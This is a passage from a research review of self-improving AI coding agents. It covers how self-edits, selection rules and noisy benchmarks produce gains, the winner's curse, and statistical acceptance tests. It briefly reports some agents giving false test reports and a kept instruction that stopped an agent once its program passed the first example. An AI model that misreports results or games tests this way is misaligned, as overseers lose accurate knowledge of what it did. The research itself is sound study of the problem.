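The gap emerged during the runs. On SWE-bench, the viable share rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second under self-editing, but fell from 42% to 23% under the fixed editor. In a model He fitted to both benchmarks together, each 10-point rise in the parent's score cut the odds of a working child by about 60% when the fixed editor made the change, but raised them slightly when the agent edited itself. A possible reason is that the initial agent can only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as the code grows.

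### Edits that work

A working edit usually helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In the main SWE-bench run, out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 that the parent had failed and broke about 6 that the parent had solved. The mean gain of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 1.2 points (7.2 divided by the square root of 39), so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The means in the other two runs are too.

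Some of the variation between edits is test noise, because Zhang and colleagues tested each agent only once. If the edits in the run without an archive had no effect, their standard deviation of 3.3 points would be entirely noise. Assuming the same noise in the main run, He estimates the real spread of its edits' effects as √(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points. The true figure may be lower, because the main run's agents solved closer to half of their tasks, and scores vary more by chance near that level.

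He does not report the share of edits that helped, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.1 points and a standard deviation of 6.4, and effects smaller than one task in 58 (1.7 points) count as neutral, then about 46% of working edits are helpful, 33% harmful and 21% neutral. Of all attempts, about 23% are helpful, 16% harmful, 10% neutral and 51% non-viable. If the true mean is zero instead, about 19% of attempts are helpful and 19% harmful.

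The average effect was also near zero in an experiment with other models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026; Sheng He, a different researcher) started with a simple agent that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. One of their search methods has no way to rank its first eight proposals, so it applies the earliest one. They tested the resulting agents on held-out tasks, with twelve runs in each of four settings.

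| Model and benchmark | Unedited agent | After one arbitrary edit | After a full search with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 81.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 22.2% | 25.7% |

One arbitrary edit changed the average score by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. The last column shows the results of a search that tested 144 or 176 edited agents and returned the best scorer, which gained between 3.7 and 6.6 points.

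*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports the score of every version in a 15-step run of its system, SICA. Each new version is an edit of the best one so far, judged on benchmark scores, cost and speed. The score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%, but only four of the 15 edits set a new record, and the version just before the 53% one scored 27%. Three edits set a record on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and none of them did so on SWE-bench. The fourth version scored 38% on SWE-bench, up from 22% for the version before it, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64% to 54%. With 50 tasks per benchmark, some of these swings must be noise. Still, a gain on one coding benchmark did not guarantee a gain on another, let alone better conduct, such as avoiding the false test reports that some DGM agents gave.

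AIDE², another agent that rewrites itself, kept only seven versions in 100 steps. Darzi and colleagues note that its rule is stricter, since it keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

### Whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it

A near-zero average is surprising because DGM's edits are not random. In most rounds, the reasoning model that suggests the change works from the log of one task that the parent failed, including the results of hidden tests. If that log guides the edit, the child should solve this task more often than it solves the parent's other failures. He calls this advantage directedness. For an edit prompted by failure e, it is

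d = Y(e) − Ȳ(F \ {e}),

where F is the set of tasks that the parent failed, Y is 1 for a task that the child solves and 0 for one that it does not, and Ȳ is the average of Y over the remaining failures.

DGM picks the failed task at random, which makes it possible to test whether the choice of task influences the edit. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the choice had no influence, the chosen task had a 4 in 40 chance of being among those solved. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of chosen tasks that undirected edits would be expected to fix. The idea goes back to Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who in 1943 tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus in response to exposure or through mutations that arise regardless.

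Of the 145 edits that He could test in this way, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the parents' other failures (95% confidence interval for the difference: −8.2 to +2.0 points). In the full DGM's run on SWE-bench, none of 23 edits repaired its target. He also looked for a broader benefit to tasks in the same programming language or repository, and found none distinguishable from chance. The test had a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage and a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point one, so it could have missed a small advantage.

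The feedback may still have been useful despite this null result. If all of a parent's failures share one cause, an edit that removes that cause repairs the chosen task no more often than the others, even though no edit could be more useful. Zhang and colleagues told the reasoning model to propose general improvements rather than fixes for a particular task, and the coding agent that carries out the proposal is not shown the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures from two repositories led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A correct diagnosis can also fail to produce a repair if the task needs two improvements and the edit makes only the first.

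In some rounds, DGM replaces the failed task with a goal that its designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers. These edits raised the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on a failed task. One of the goals was to stop the agent from exceeding the amount of text that its model can process. Among the children that worked and reached the second stage of testing, every child with this goal exceeded the limit less often than its parent. But counting only these children would greatly overstate the goal's effect, because only 18% of attempts with the goal got that far, compared with 40% of other attempts. Over all attempts, the goal raised the chance of producing a working child with fewer such failures by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be luck.

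Edits may improve if the editor has more evidence. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the editor compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With equal numbers of tests and edits, their system solved 78.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, three more tasks than a system whose editor sees one attempt at a time (73.3%). The gap was much larger on Polyglot, at 93.2% against 77.9%. Liu and colleagues made few repeat runs, so luck may account for part of the difference, and they did not test directedness.

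### How selection can raise the score when the average edit adds nothing

Agents can improve from 20% to 50% even if the average edit doesn't help. If the true effects of edits average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten children of the same parent will on average be about 10 points better than the parent. If the test correctly identified the best child each time, and that child became the parent of the next ten, three rounds would take an agent from 20% to 50%. Children also have to inherit most of their parent's quality. They did in the main run, where the children of a parent that scored 10 points higher scored about 6.5 points higher.

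He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times on this assumption. He drew each edit's true effect from a distribution with a mean of zero and the spread of true effects estimated for that run, and narrowed the spread as the agent approached a perfect score. The simulation also used each run's measured viability, an estimate of test noise, and DGM's rules for choosing parents.

| SWE-bench run | Best score in the real run | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
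|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| Initial agent makes all edits | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The run without an archive tells us the most about the edits themselves, because every working child replaces its parent regardless of score. The final score is therefore the starting score plus the effects of all the edits, good and bad, plus noise. The run began at 20% and never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds. If each of the 25 edits in the table had added the 1.1 points measured in the main run, the score would have passed 45%. He calculates that this result is hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per edit, although smaller gains remain possible.

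The simulations show that selection among edits with an average effect of zero could have produced the observed rise, but not that it did. The spread, viability and noise used in the simulation came from the same runs it then reproduced, so the agreement is not an independent prediction. The ranges are also so wide that any result for the full DGM between 37% and 65% would have counted as a match. A model in which the average edit adds a fraction of a point would probably fit too.

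These ranges are also wide enough to weaken a comparison that Zhang and colleagues rely on. On SWE-bench, the full DGM reached 50% and the fixed-editor version 39%, but each figure lies inside the other version's simulated range (39% only just), so the difference could be due to chance. Polyglot gives stronger evidence of a real difference, since three repeat runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the fixed-editor version reached 28%.

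Other systems make edits that clearly help on average. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe one called ELITE in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. It improved its agent from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, without using any task scores in the loop. In each round, ELITE writes several separate improvements to the same parent. A language model then reads the code of those that run, decides which are compatible, and writes a single child that combines them. The child replaces its parent if it passes automatic checks that it works. DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that also tests its agents on tasks, reached 86.7% and 88.3% from the same starting point.

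ELITE gained more than 25 points without using scores, so the gain cannot come from choosing high scorers. The language model's reading of the code is still a form of selection, and the checks also matter, since performance collapsed without them. Even so, DGM's run without an archive also ignored scores and made no real progress. Compared with that run, ELITE's result suggests that the near-zero average comes from DGM's procedure and the models it used rather than from self-editing in general.

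### Sound instructions and planted errors

The DGM logs cannot show what would happen if the editor saw the failure directly or if the cause of the failures were known. A smaller experiment included both conditions. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short page of instructions. It then revised the page after seeing one failed question, its own response and the correct answer. The model scored 79.4% with a sound version of the page and 53.3% with a version containing three planted errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

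Feedback did direct the repairs here. Of 27 revisions to the sound page, 14 fixed the failed question that had prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. With planted errors, revisions fixed the failed question shown 61% of the time and the other failed questions 24% of the time.

However, directed repairs lowered the sound page's score by an average of 19.0 points, and only 4 of the 27 revisions (15%) raised it. Of 28 revisions to the page with planted errors, 21 (75%) raised the score, and the average gain across all 28 was 5.4 points. The editor, the questions and the type of feedback were the same for both pages, so the share of helpful changes depended heavily on the state of the page before revision.

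Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If a parent fails F of N questions, and a revision repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the correct answers, the score changes by

Δ = [rF − b(N − F)] / N.

The sound page left 37 failures and 143 correct answers. Revisions repaired 28% of the failures and broke 31% of the correct answers, gaining about 10 and losing about 44. To break even at that repair rate, they could have broken no more than 7%. The page with planted errors left 84 failures and 96 correct answers, so revisions could break up to 22% of the correct answers without a net loss, and they broke only 11%. As a loop improves its agent, there are fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break, so the share of edits that help should fall unless edits also break a smaller share of correct answers. The DGM logs are consistent with this, since the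 mean change per edit dropped by 2.1 points every ten generations.

Much of the damage came from rewriting one line, present in both pages, about keeping the reasoning short and writing the answer in a fixed format. Eighteen of the 27 revisions to the sound page rewrote this line and lost 26.0 points on average, while the nine that kept it lost 4.9. When He allowed longer responses and accepted other answer formats, the average loss over all 27 shrank to 9.8 points.

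The editor was also poor at recognising the planted errors. One was an instruction to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". None of the 12 revisions prompted by such failures counteracted the instruction, and two stated it more firmly. A 4-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the models in current coding agents, so these rates are a poor guide to what stronger editors would do.

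In a second study, He moved the format line so the editor couldn't change it and scored the revisions on held-out questions. Revisions to the sound page now lowered the score by an average of only 0.2 to 1.0 points. To isolate the effect of feedback, He showed the editor either the target failure or a different failure of the same type. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 points more often when shown the target failure. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

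In the same study, edits also improved an agent without planted errors. The agent, which answers questions about a shop by writing short programs, made systematic mistakes of its own, such as comparing dollars with cents. Edits raised its held-out score by 9.8 points when He told the editor which part of the code to change. Most of the gains in these experiments came where many failures had one cause that an edit could remove.

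He also ran loops of eight revisions that kept a new version whenever its score on a separate set of questions did not drop. The loops gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions when they started from a page with a planted error, and about half a point when they started from the sound page. Over both starting points, they kept around 40% of the versions they tested, so the keep rate was again a poor guide to how much the changes helped.

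### Whether better agents make better edits

Zhang and colleagues interpret DGM's rising score as compounding self-improvement. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so they argue that an agent with a better coding score should also be better at improving itself. They point out that the version with a fixed editor improved early and then levelled off.

He found no sign that better agents make more valuable edits. In the main run, a parent that scored 10 points higher produced edits whose effect was 1.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-editing did improve the share of edits that gave a working agent. This is a kind of compounding, because there are more working candidates to select from. But the share started at 43%, so it can grow by a factor of at most about 2.3. He compares this to the evolution of mutational robustness, in which organisms come to tolerate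 mutations better without the mutations becoming more useful.

In *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to DGM, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept that coding skill and skill at self-improvement need not go together outside coding. Their agents can also rewrite the procedure that plans and makes the edits, and some added a memory of past attempts and a record of performance. The researchers took agents that had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them build graders for mathematics solutions. The agents remained effective, and nearly all of the benefit came from the editing procedure rather than the part that solves tasks. This is more direct evidence that the ability to improve can itself improve, although the researchers say they have not yet established self-accelerating progress.

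If benchmark scores measured the ability to self-improve, high scorers should have the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.285 for the measure DGM uses to choose parents and 0.444 for the one SICA uses. The higher correlation means that an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best score.

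Their alternative uses the clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. It pools the test results of the whole group:

estimate = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch that contained its best descendant. On SWE-bench, the clade measure's correlation with the best descendant's score was then 0.778, against 0.444 for SICA's measure. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since one agent's score on a few tasks is noisy and a clade combines many tests. The 0.778 was also calculated with more weight on agents that had more tests behind their estimates. With equal weights it falls to 0.512 and SICA's stays at 0.444, so the advantage becomes small. On Polyglot, equal weights make the advantage larger, at 0.873 against 0.357 for DGM's measure.

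The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by this estimate. With a budget of 800 task evaluations, it raised an agent from 40% to 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. DGM reached 53.3% with the same budget, a difference of two tasks. SICA reached 50.0%, but ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations. If an agent's own score predicts its descendants' performance so poorly, a loop that always edits the top scorer will often pass over better lineages. That would help explain why the greedy version of DGM, the strictest of the four in its choice of parents, finished about 10 points below the full version on SWE-bench and 8 below on Polyglot.

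## Selection strength: threshold, number of candidates and accuracy

Simulations of the DGM runs showed that selection can produce large gains even from edits that do not help on average. The size of those gains depends on how strictly the loop selects. A loop can select more strictly by requiring a larger measured gain before keeping a change, comparing more candidates and keeping only the best, or scoring each candidate more accurately.

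A higher threshold rejects helpful changes along with harmful ones. More candidates give the loop more good changes to choose from, but also more changes that score well by chance. Only a more accurate score lets the loop keep more helpful changes and fewer harmful ones.

### A model of one decision

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop with a single incumbent. In each round, it tests several candidates on the same items and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the incumbent. They call this rule greedy acceptance, or keep-if-better. The model uses these quantities:

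| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | true effect of a candidate, compared with the incumbent |
| g | measured gain of the candidate on the test items |
| μ | average of δ over all proposals (the proposal bias) |
| s | standard deviation of δ, or how much proposals differ in true quality |
| K | number of candidates per round |
| n | number of test items |
| v | noise per item: the variance of the difference between candidate and incumbent on one item |
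| e² = v/n | variance of the noise in g |

The noise comes from items on which one version is right and the other is wrong. If that happens on 10% of items, v is about 0.1. In the experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

With v = 0.1, the noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(0.1/16) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points, for 16 test items and 2.0 points for 256. A change that lowers the true score by 2 points still beats the incumbent if noise raises its measured gain by more than 2 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens 40% of the time with 16 items and 16% of the time with 256. The figures fall to about 24% and 13% because real scores move in whole items and keep-if-better rejects ties. A change that lowers the true score by 8 points passes 16% of the time with 16 items and practically never with 256. When it passes with 16 items, its measured gain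 averages about 4 points.

Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for testing on more items. According to the bell-curve calculation, with 16 items and a threshold of zero, the loop keeps 60% of the changes that truly gain 2 points and 40% of those that lose 2 points. Raising the threshold to 5 points lowers these shares to 35% and 19%. With 256 items and a threshold of zero, they are 84% and 16%.

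### The winner's curse

A candidate can come first by being good or by being lucky, so the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Let S be the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate in its round, and R its true advantage. On average,

S = κ_K √(s² + e²) and R = h²S, where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Here κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16, and h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences. R = h²S is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. The remainder, (1 − h²)S, is the winner's curse.

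In one of Hu and Tang's pilots, a language model with 7 billion parameters rewrote its own instruction for classifying questions. After the first round, its rewrites had μ = −7.2 and s = 7.2 points. With v = 0.1 and 16 test items, h² is 0.45. The top-scoring of four candidates then scores 11.0 points above the average candidate, but its true advantage is only 5.0 points, so the winner's curse is 6.0 points. With 16 candidates, the true advantage rises to 8.6 points and the curse to 10.3. With four candidates and 256 items, the true advantage is 7.1 points and the curse is 0.5. Adding candidates therefore increases both the true advantage and the curse, while adding test items increases the true advantage and nearly eliminates the curse.

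These formulas treat the candidates' errors as independent, but all the candidates in a round are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent scored low by chance, they all look better than they are. This shared error does not change which candidate comes first, but it can change whether the winner beats the incumbent. It made up roughly half of the noise variance in the experiments, and the full model treats it separately.

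### The best threshold

A loop that knows μ and s can correct for noise. If it tests one candidate and measures a gain of g, its best estimate of the true effect lies between g and the average for all proposals:

expected δ = μ + h²(g − μ).

The loop should keep the candidate if this estimate is above zero. Solving for g gives the best threshold,

τ* = −μe²/s².

The threshold rises when proposals are more harmful on average, when the test is noisier, or when proposals differ less from one another. For the later rounds of the pilot, it is 8.7 points with 16 test items and 0.5 points with 256.

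The first round of the same pilot had μ = +4.9 and s = 4.8 points, because almost any rewrite improves a one-sentence instruction. With 16 items, the best threshold is −13.3 points, so the loop should keep a rewrite even if it scores 13 points worse. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would set the threshold at about 13 points in both phases, which is too strict in the later rounds and far too strict in the first. When the test is noisy, keep-if-better is the best rule only if μ is zero.

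The formula assumes independent errors and ignores how a decision affects later rounds. Estimating μ and s normally requires a pilot run with a large test set. As a safeguard, Hu and Tang's version of the rule also rejects any change with a negative measured gain.

### The three kinds of strictness compared

The next table applies the model to the later rounds of the pilot, with v = 0.1, independent errors and fresh test items. About 16% of proposals help. The first row is the baseline, and each of the other rows makes one part of the selection stricter.

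| Rule | Rounds that keep a change | Average measured gain of kept changes | Average true effect of kept changes | Kept changes that harm | Helpful proposals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, 16 items, threshold 0 | 25% | +6.4 | −1.0 | 58% | 67% |
| Threshold raised to 8.7 points | 7% | +13.4 | +2.1 | 35% | 28% |
| 16 candidates | 99% | +11.8 | +1.4 | 41% | 23% |
| 256 items | 17% | +4.0 | +3.2 | 18% | 86% |

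The higher threshold makes the average kept change helpful, but it rejects almost three-quarters of the helpful proposals. It also makes the log more misleading, since the kept changes appear to gain 13.4 points but actually gain only 2.1.

The last two rows use the same number of runs, one testing 16 candidates on 16 items each and the other testing one candidate on 256 items. The loop with 16 candidates improves by 1.4 points per round, against 0.5 with one candidate, because most single-candidate rounds end with no change kept. But 41% of the changes kept with 16 candidates are harmful, and each harmful change adds about 10 points of false gain to the record.

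Hu and Tang tried several ways of dividing 256 tests per round between candidates and items. The results differed by no more than repeat runs did, so the experiment was too small to show which division is best.

### Most rewrites after the first did harm

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The models started from instructions such as "Classify the question." In each round, a model received four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction.

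In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, 75 to 100% of first-round candidates beat the starting instruction. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Rewrites by stronger models helped about as often as those by weaker ones. With 16 items, the winner's true advantage over the other candidates was 1 to 51% of its measured advantage. The model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.06.

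Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in writing before the first run of the main study, and they repeated each loop eight times. The table shows the results for keep-if-better. Inflation is the final score on the loop's own test items minus the held-out score.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
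| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores were thus 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it made no significant difference to the held-out gain on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. A likely reason is that the proposals contained few improvements. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) points out that a keep rule can only select among behaviours that the underlying model already produces.

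On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Loops using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern on TREC when they started from a competent instruction. With 16 items, their own scores rose by an average of 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, their own scores rose by 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6.

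### Reused test items and lock-in

The formulas above apply to a fresh set of test items, but most loops reuse the same items in every round. This changes the comparison because a measured gain includes both the candidate's error and the incumbent's. If the incumbent's score was lucky, like the one that blocked the helpful proposal E in the invented example, it in effect raises the threshold for later candidates unless they inherit the same luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

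With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, it grew from zero to 1.7 points. Candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and probably share some of its luck, so only part of the inflation is likely to act as a threshold. If all of it did, the threshold in the later rounds of a 16-item loop would be stricter than the 8.7 points recommended for the pilot.

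It is uncertain whether lock-in blocks many real improvements. In runs with 256 items, the share of candidates that scored better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points fell almost as far, from 32% to 2.3%, so the loops were mostly running out of clear improvements. Another 14% of the late candidates showed a gain of less than 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 600 held-out items.

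Drawing new test items every round would remove the hidden threshold. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the loops kept 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, compared with 16 changes, 25% of them harmful, when the loops reused their items. The held-out gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 points with reused ones. The comparison is weak evidence because there were only three runs of each kind and the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates per round. Still, the result fits the model, in which keep-if-better on fresh items leads to a steady decline when most proposals are harmful and differ too little to be distinguished by the test.

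### Many candidates or many test items

Experiments with two prompt optimizers help separate the effect of the number of candidates from the effect of score accuracy. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them, so a larger test set changes the accuracy of the scores while the candidates stay almost the same. On TREC, the chosen instruction gained 5.8 points on held-out data when the test set had 16 items and 11.4 points when it had 256. On Banking77, the optimizer's scores with 16 items implied a gain of 5 points, but the chosen instruction was 1.6 points worse than the starting one.

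GEPA, by contrast, keeps writing new candidates until its budget runs out, so a smaller test set allows more of them. After 2,250 tests on TREC, it had collected 91 programs with a 16-item test set and 9 with a 256-item set. The held-out gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, which suggests that the extra candidates made up for the noisier score. GEPA's own scores implied gains of 45.0 and 17.0 points, so the 16-item version overstated its progress by more than 26 points. Although both versions ran the same number of tests, the 16-item version also made over ten times as many calls to the model that writes the instructions.

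### Replacing keep-if-better with a sequential test

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that a loop with keep-if-better amounts to a researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one small dataset and believes every positive result. PACE replaces the rule with a test that works like a series of bets:

1. The loop starts each comparison with a stake of 1 and runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items.
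2. If only the candidate gets an item right, the stake grows by half. If only the incumbent does, the stake halves. Ties leave it unchanged.
3. The loop keeps the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the items run out first, it rejects the candidate.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. Reaching 20 takes strong evidence. Seven wins without a loss bring the stake to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. Each loss takes nearly two more wins to offset.

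The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could keep about five. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if a loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses its items.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own instructions, using 40 test items and a separate set of 120 to check the results. In the first experiment, the starting instruction contained a planted harmful line, so the proposal to remove it was certain to help a great deal. Keep-if-better kept about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate set. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful line. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better 54, but keep-if-better's results varied so much between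 runs that the difference could be due to chance. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE.

In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. Keep-if-better kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% did not help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE kept fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

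### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules over whole runs. The first rule chooses the best candidate on half of the items and confirms it on the other half. The second uses the pilot's μ and s to estimate each candidate's true effect. The third is McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results. The table gives the results with 16 reused items.

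| Rule | Changes kept in 32 runs | Harmful ones | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 69 | 19 | +13.7 | +14.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Select, then confirm | 31 | 5 | +15.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Pilot-based rule | 50 | 15 | +12.4 | +11.5 | +0.5 | −4.3 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 3 | 0 | +6.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the stricter rules beat keep-if-better overall. The pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, although both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test kept no harmful changes but missed most of the available gain on TREC. With 16 items, it needs at least five wins and no losses to accept a change, which is a measured gain of 31 points.

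Unlike the stricter rules, a more accurate score increased the number of changes kept. With 256 items, keep-if-better kept 150 changes in 32 runs, more than twice as many as with 16 items, because it kept more of the small improvements it had missed with the noisier score. The proportion of kept changes that lowered performance by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%.

When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, keep-if-better lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the pilot-based rule gained 0.28. PACE gained only 0.02, because a candidate rarely gets eight more wins than losses on 16 items. Hu and Tang did not use PACE over whole runs, but they tried a similar betting test in smaller exploratory runs. With 16 items, this test never kept a change, which avoided losses of 4 to 5 points on Banking77 but gave up gains of 9 to 16 points on TREC.

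A rule that rejects almost everything will accept few bad changes even if it cannot tell them from good ones. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, therefore proposes comparing a strict rule with a coin flip that accepts the same share of candidates. In simulated searches for trading strategies, Zheng planted some strategies with a real advantage. When the advantage was fairly weak, choosing the best past performer picked a worthless strategy in 24% of cases. A strict set of criteria picked no worthless strategies, compared with 20% for the coin flip, but it accepted a strategy in only 5% of cases. When the advantage was stronger, the best past performer almost always had a real advantage, and in one setting the criteria's only effect was to cut the share of accepted searches to 60%.

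In the single decisions, the pilot-based rule kept a change 8% of the time, against 44% for keep-if-better, and nearly the same share of kept changes was harmful under both rules (59% and 58%). Keeping a random subset of the changes keep-if-better accepted, to match the 8% rate, would have lost about 0.1 points per decision. The pilot-based rule gained 0.28 points, so it distinguished better changes from worse ones, mainly by the size of their effects.

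### The cost in rejected improvements

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. Each loop ran for 30 rounds and tested up to 40 items per round, drawn from a pool of 200. The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model. They used a held-out set of 300 items to determine which changes count as improvements.

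| Rule | Helpful candidates kept | Kept changes that did not help | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 51% | 46% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 8% | 1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 14% | 3% | 24.8 |

PACE rejected more than nine out of ten helpful candidates but finished only 1.2 points behind keep-if-better on average, and ahead of it in two of the six settings. One reason may be that the starting agents contained planted weaknesses, so a few large repairs could provide most of the gain. A single harmful change can also undo much of a loop's gains, and keep-if-better at some point fell an average of 5.0 points below an earlier level.

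In one programming run, the keep-if-better rule accepted an instruction telling the agent to stop once its program would pass the problem's first example. The change raised the average test score from 60.5% to 64.5%, but only six of the 40 scores changed, four rising and two falling. On a held-out problem, the agent then wrote a program that was right for the first example and wrong for the second.

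TRUST, the rule that Gao and colleagues propose, requires less evidence than PACE. It keeps a candidate if the evidence rules out a loss of 10 points or more relative to the incumbent. It limits the expected share of such large losses among the kept changes to 30%. Smaller losses are permitted and can add up over a series of changes, a known weakness that statisticians who study updates to medical prediction models call bio-creep.

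A guarantee for the whole run requires more evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a loop ever keeps a change that does not help. If the limit is 5%, the first test may use half of that allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the evidence required keeps rising. For one test that makes no assumption about the noise, their formula gives about 13,000 items as enough for an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 5 points at the tenth test. A test that used the actual noise, with v = 0.1, would need about 700. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, one version of this approach kept no changes in any run and another kept three in total.

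### Why the results for PACE differ

The size of the available improvements probably explains much of the disagreement. With 40 test items, PACE can keep a change only if its measured gain is at least 20 points. The planted line lowered the score by far more than that, so removing it passed easily. When ZayxShawn planted a milder line that lowered the score by 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them, or 78%, while keep-if-better recovered all 18. Hu and Tang's loops improved in smaller steps. On TREC with 256 items, the average kept change added 3 to 4 points, and a rule that requires a measured gain of 20 points would miss most of these changes.

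Lock-in may also have helped keep-if-better in Hu and Tang's runs. The loops stored each score and reused it, so an incumbent that scored well by luck stayed hard to beat and blocked many later changes, including harmful ones. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly, so useless candidates got new chances to win. This might explain why keep-if-better retained 13 to 21 changes per run there, compared with about two in the 16-item runs.

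The two papers also count mistakes differently. ZayxShawn calls a kept change false if it does not improve accuracy, even if it does no damage. In the second experiment, every change that the 3-billion-parameter model kept was false in this sense, yet its accuracy was the same at the end as at the start. A rule that keeps 13 neutral changes can therefore reach the same score as one that keeps none, but it rewrites the agent's instructions 13 times, and those edits may affect properties that the score does not measure.

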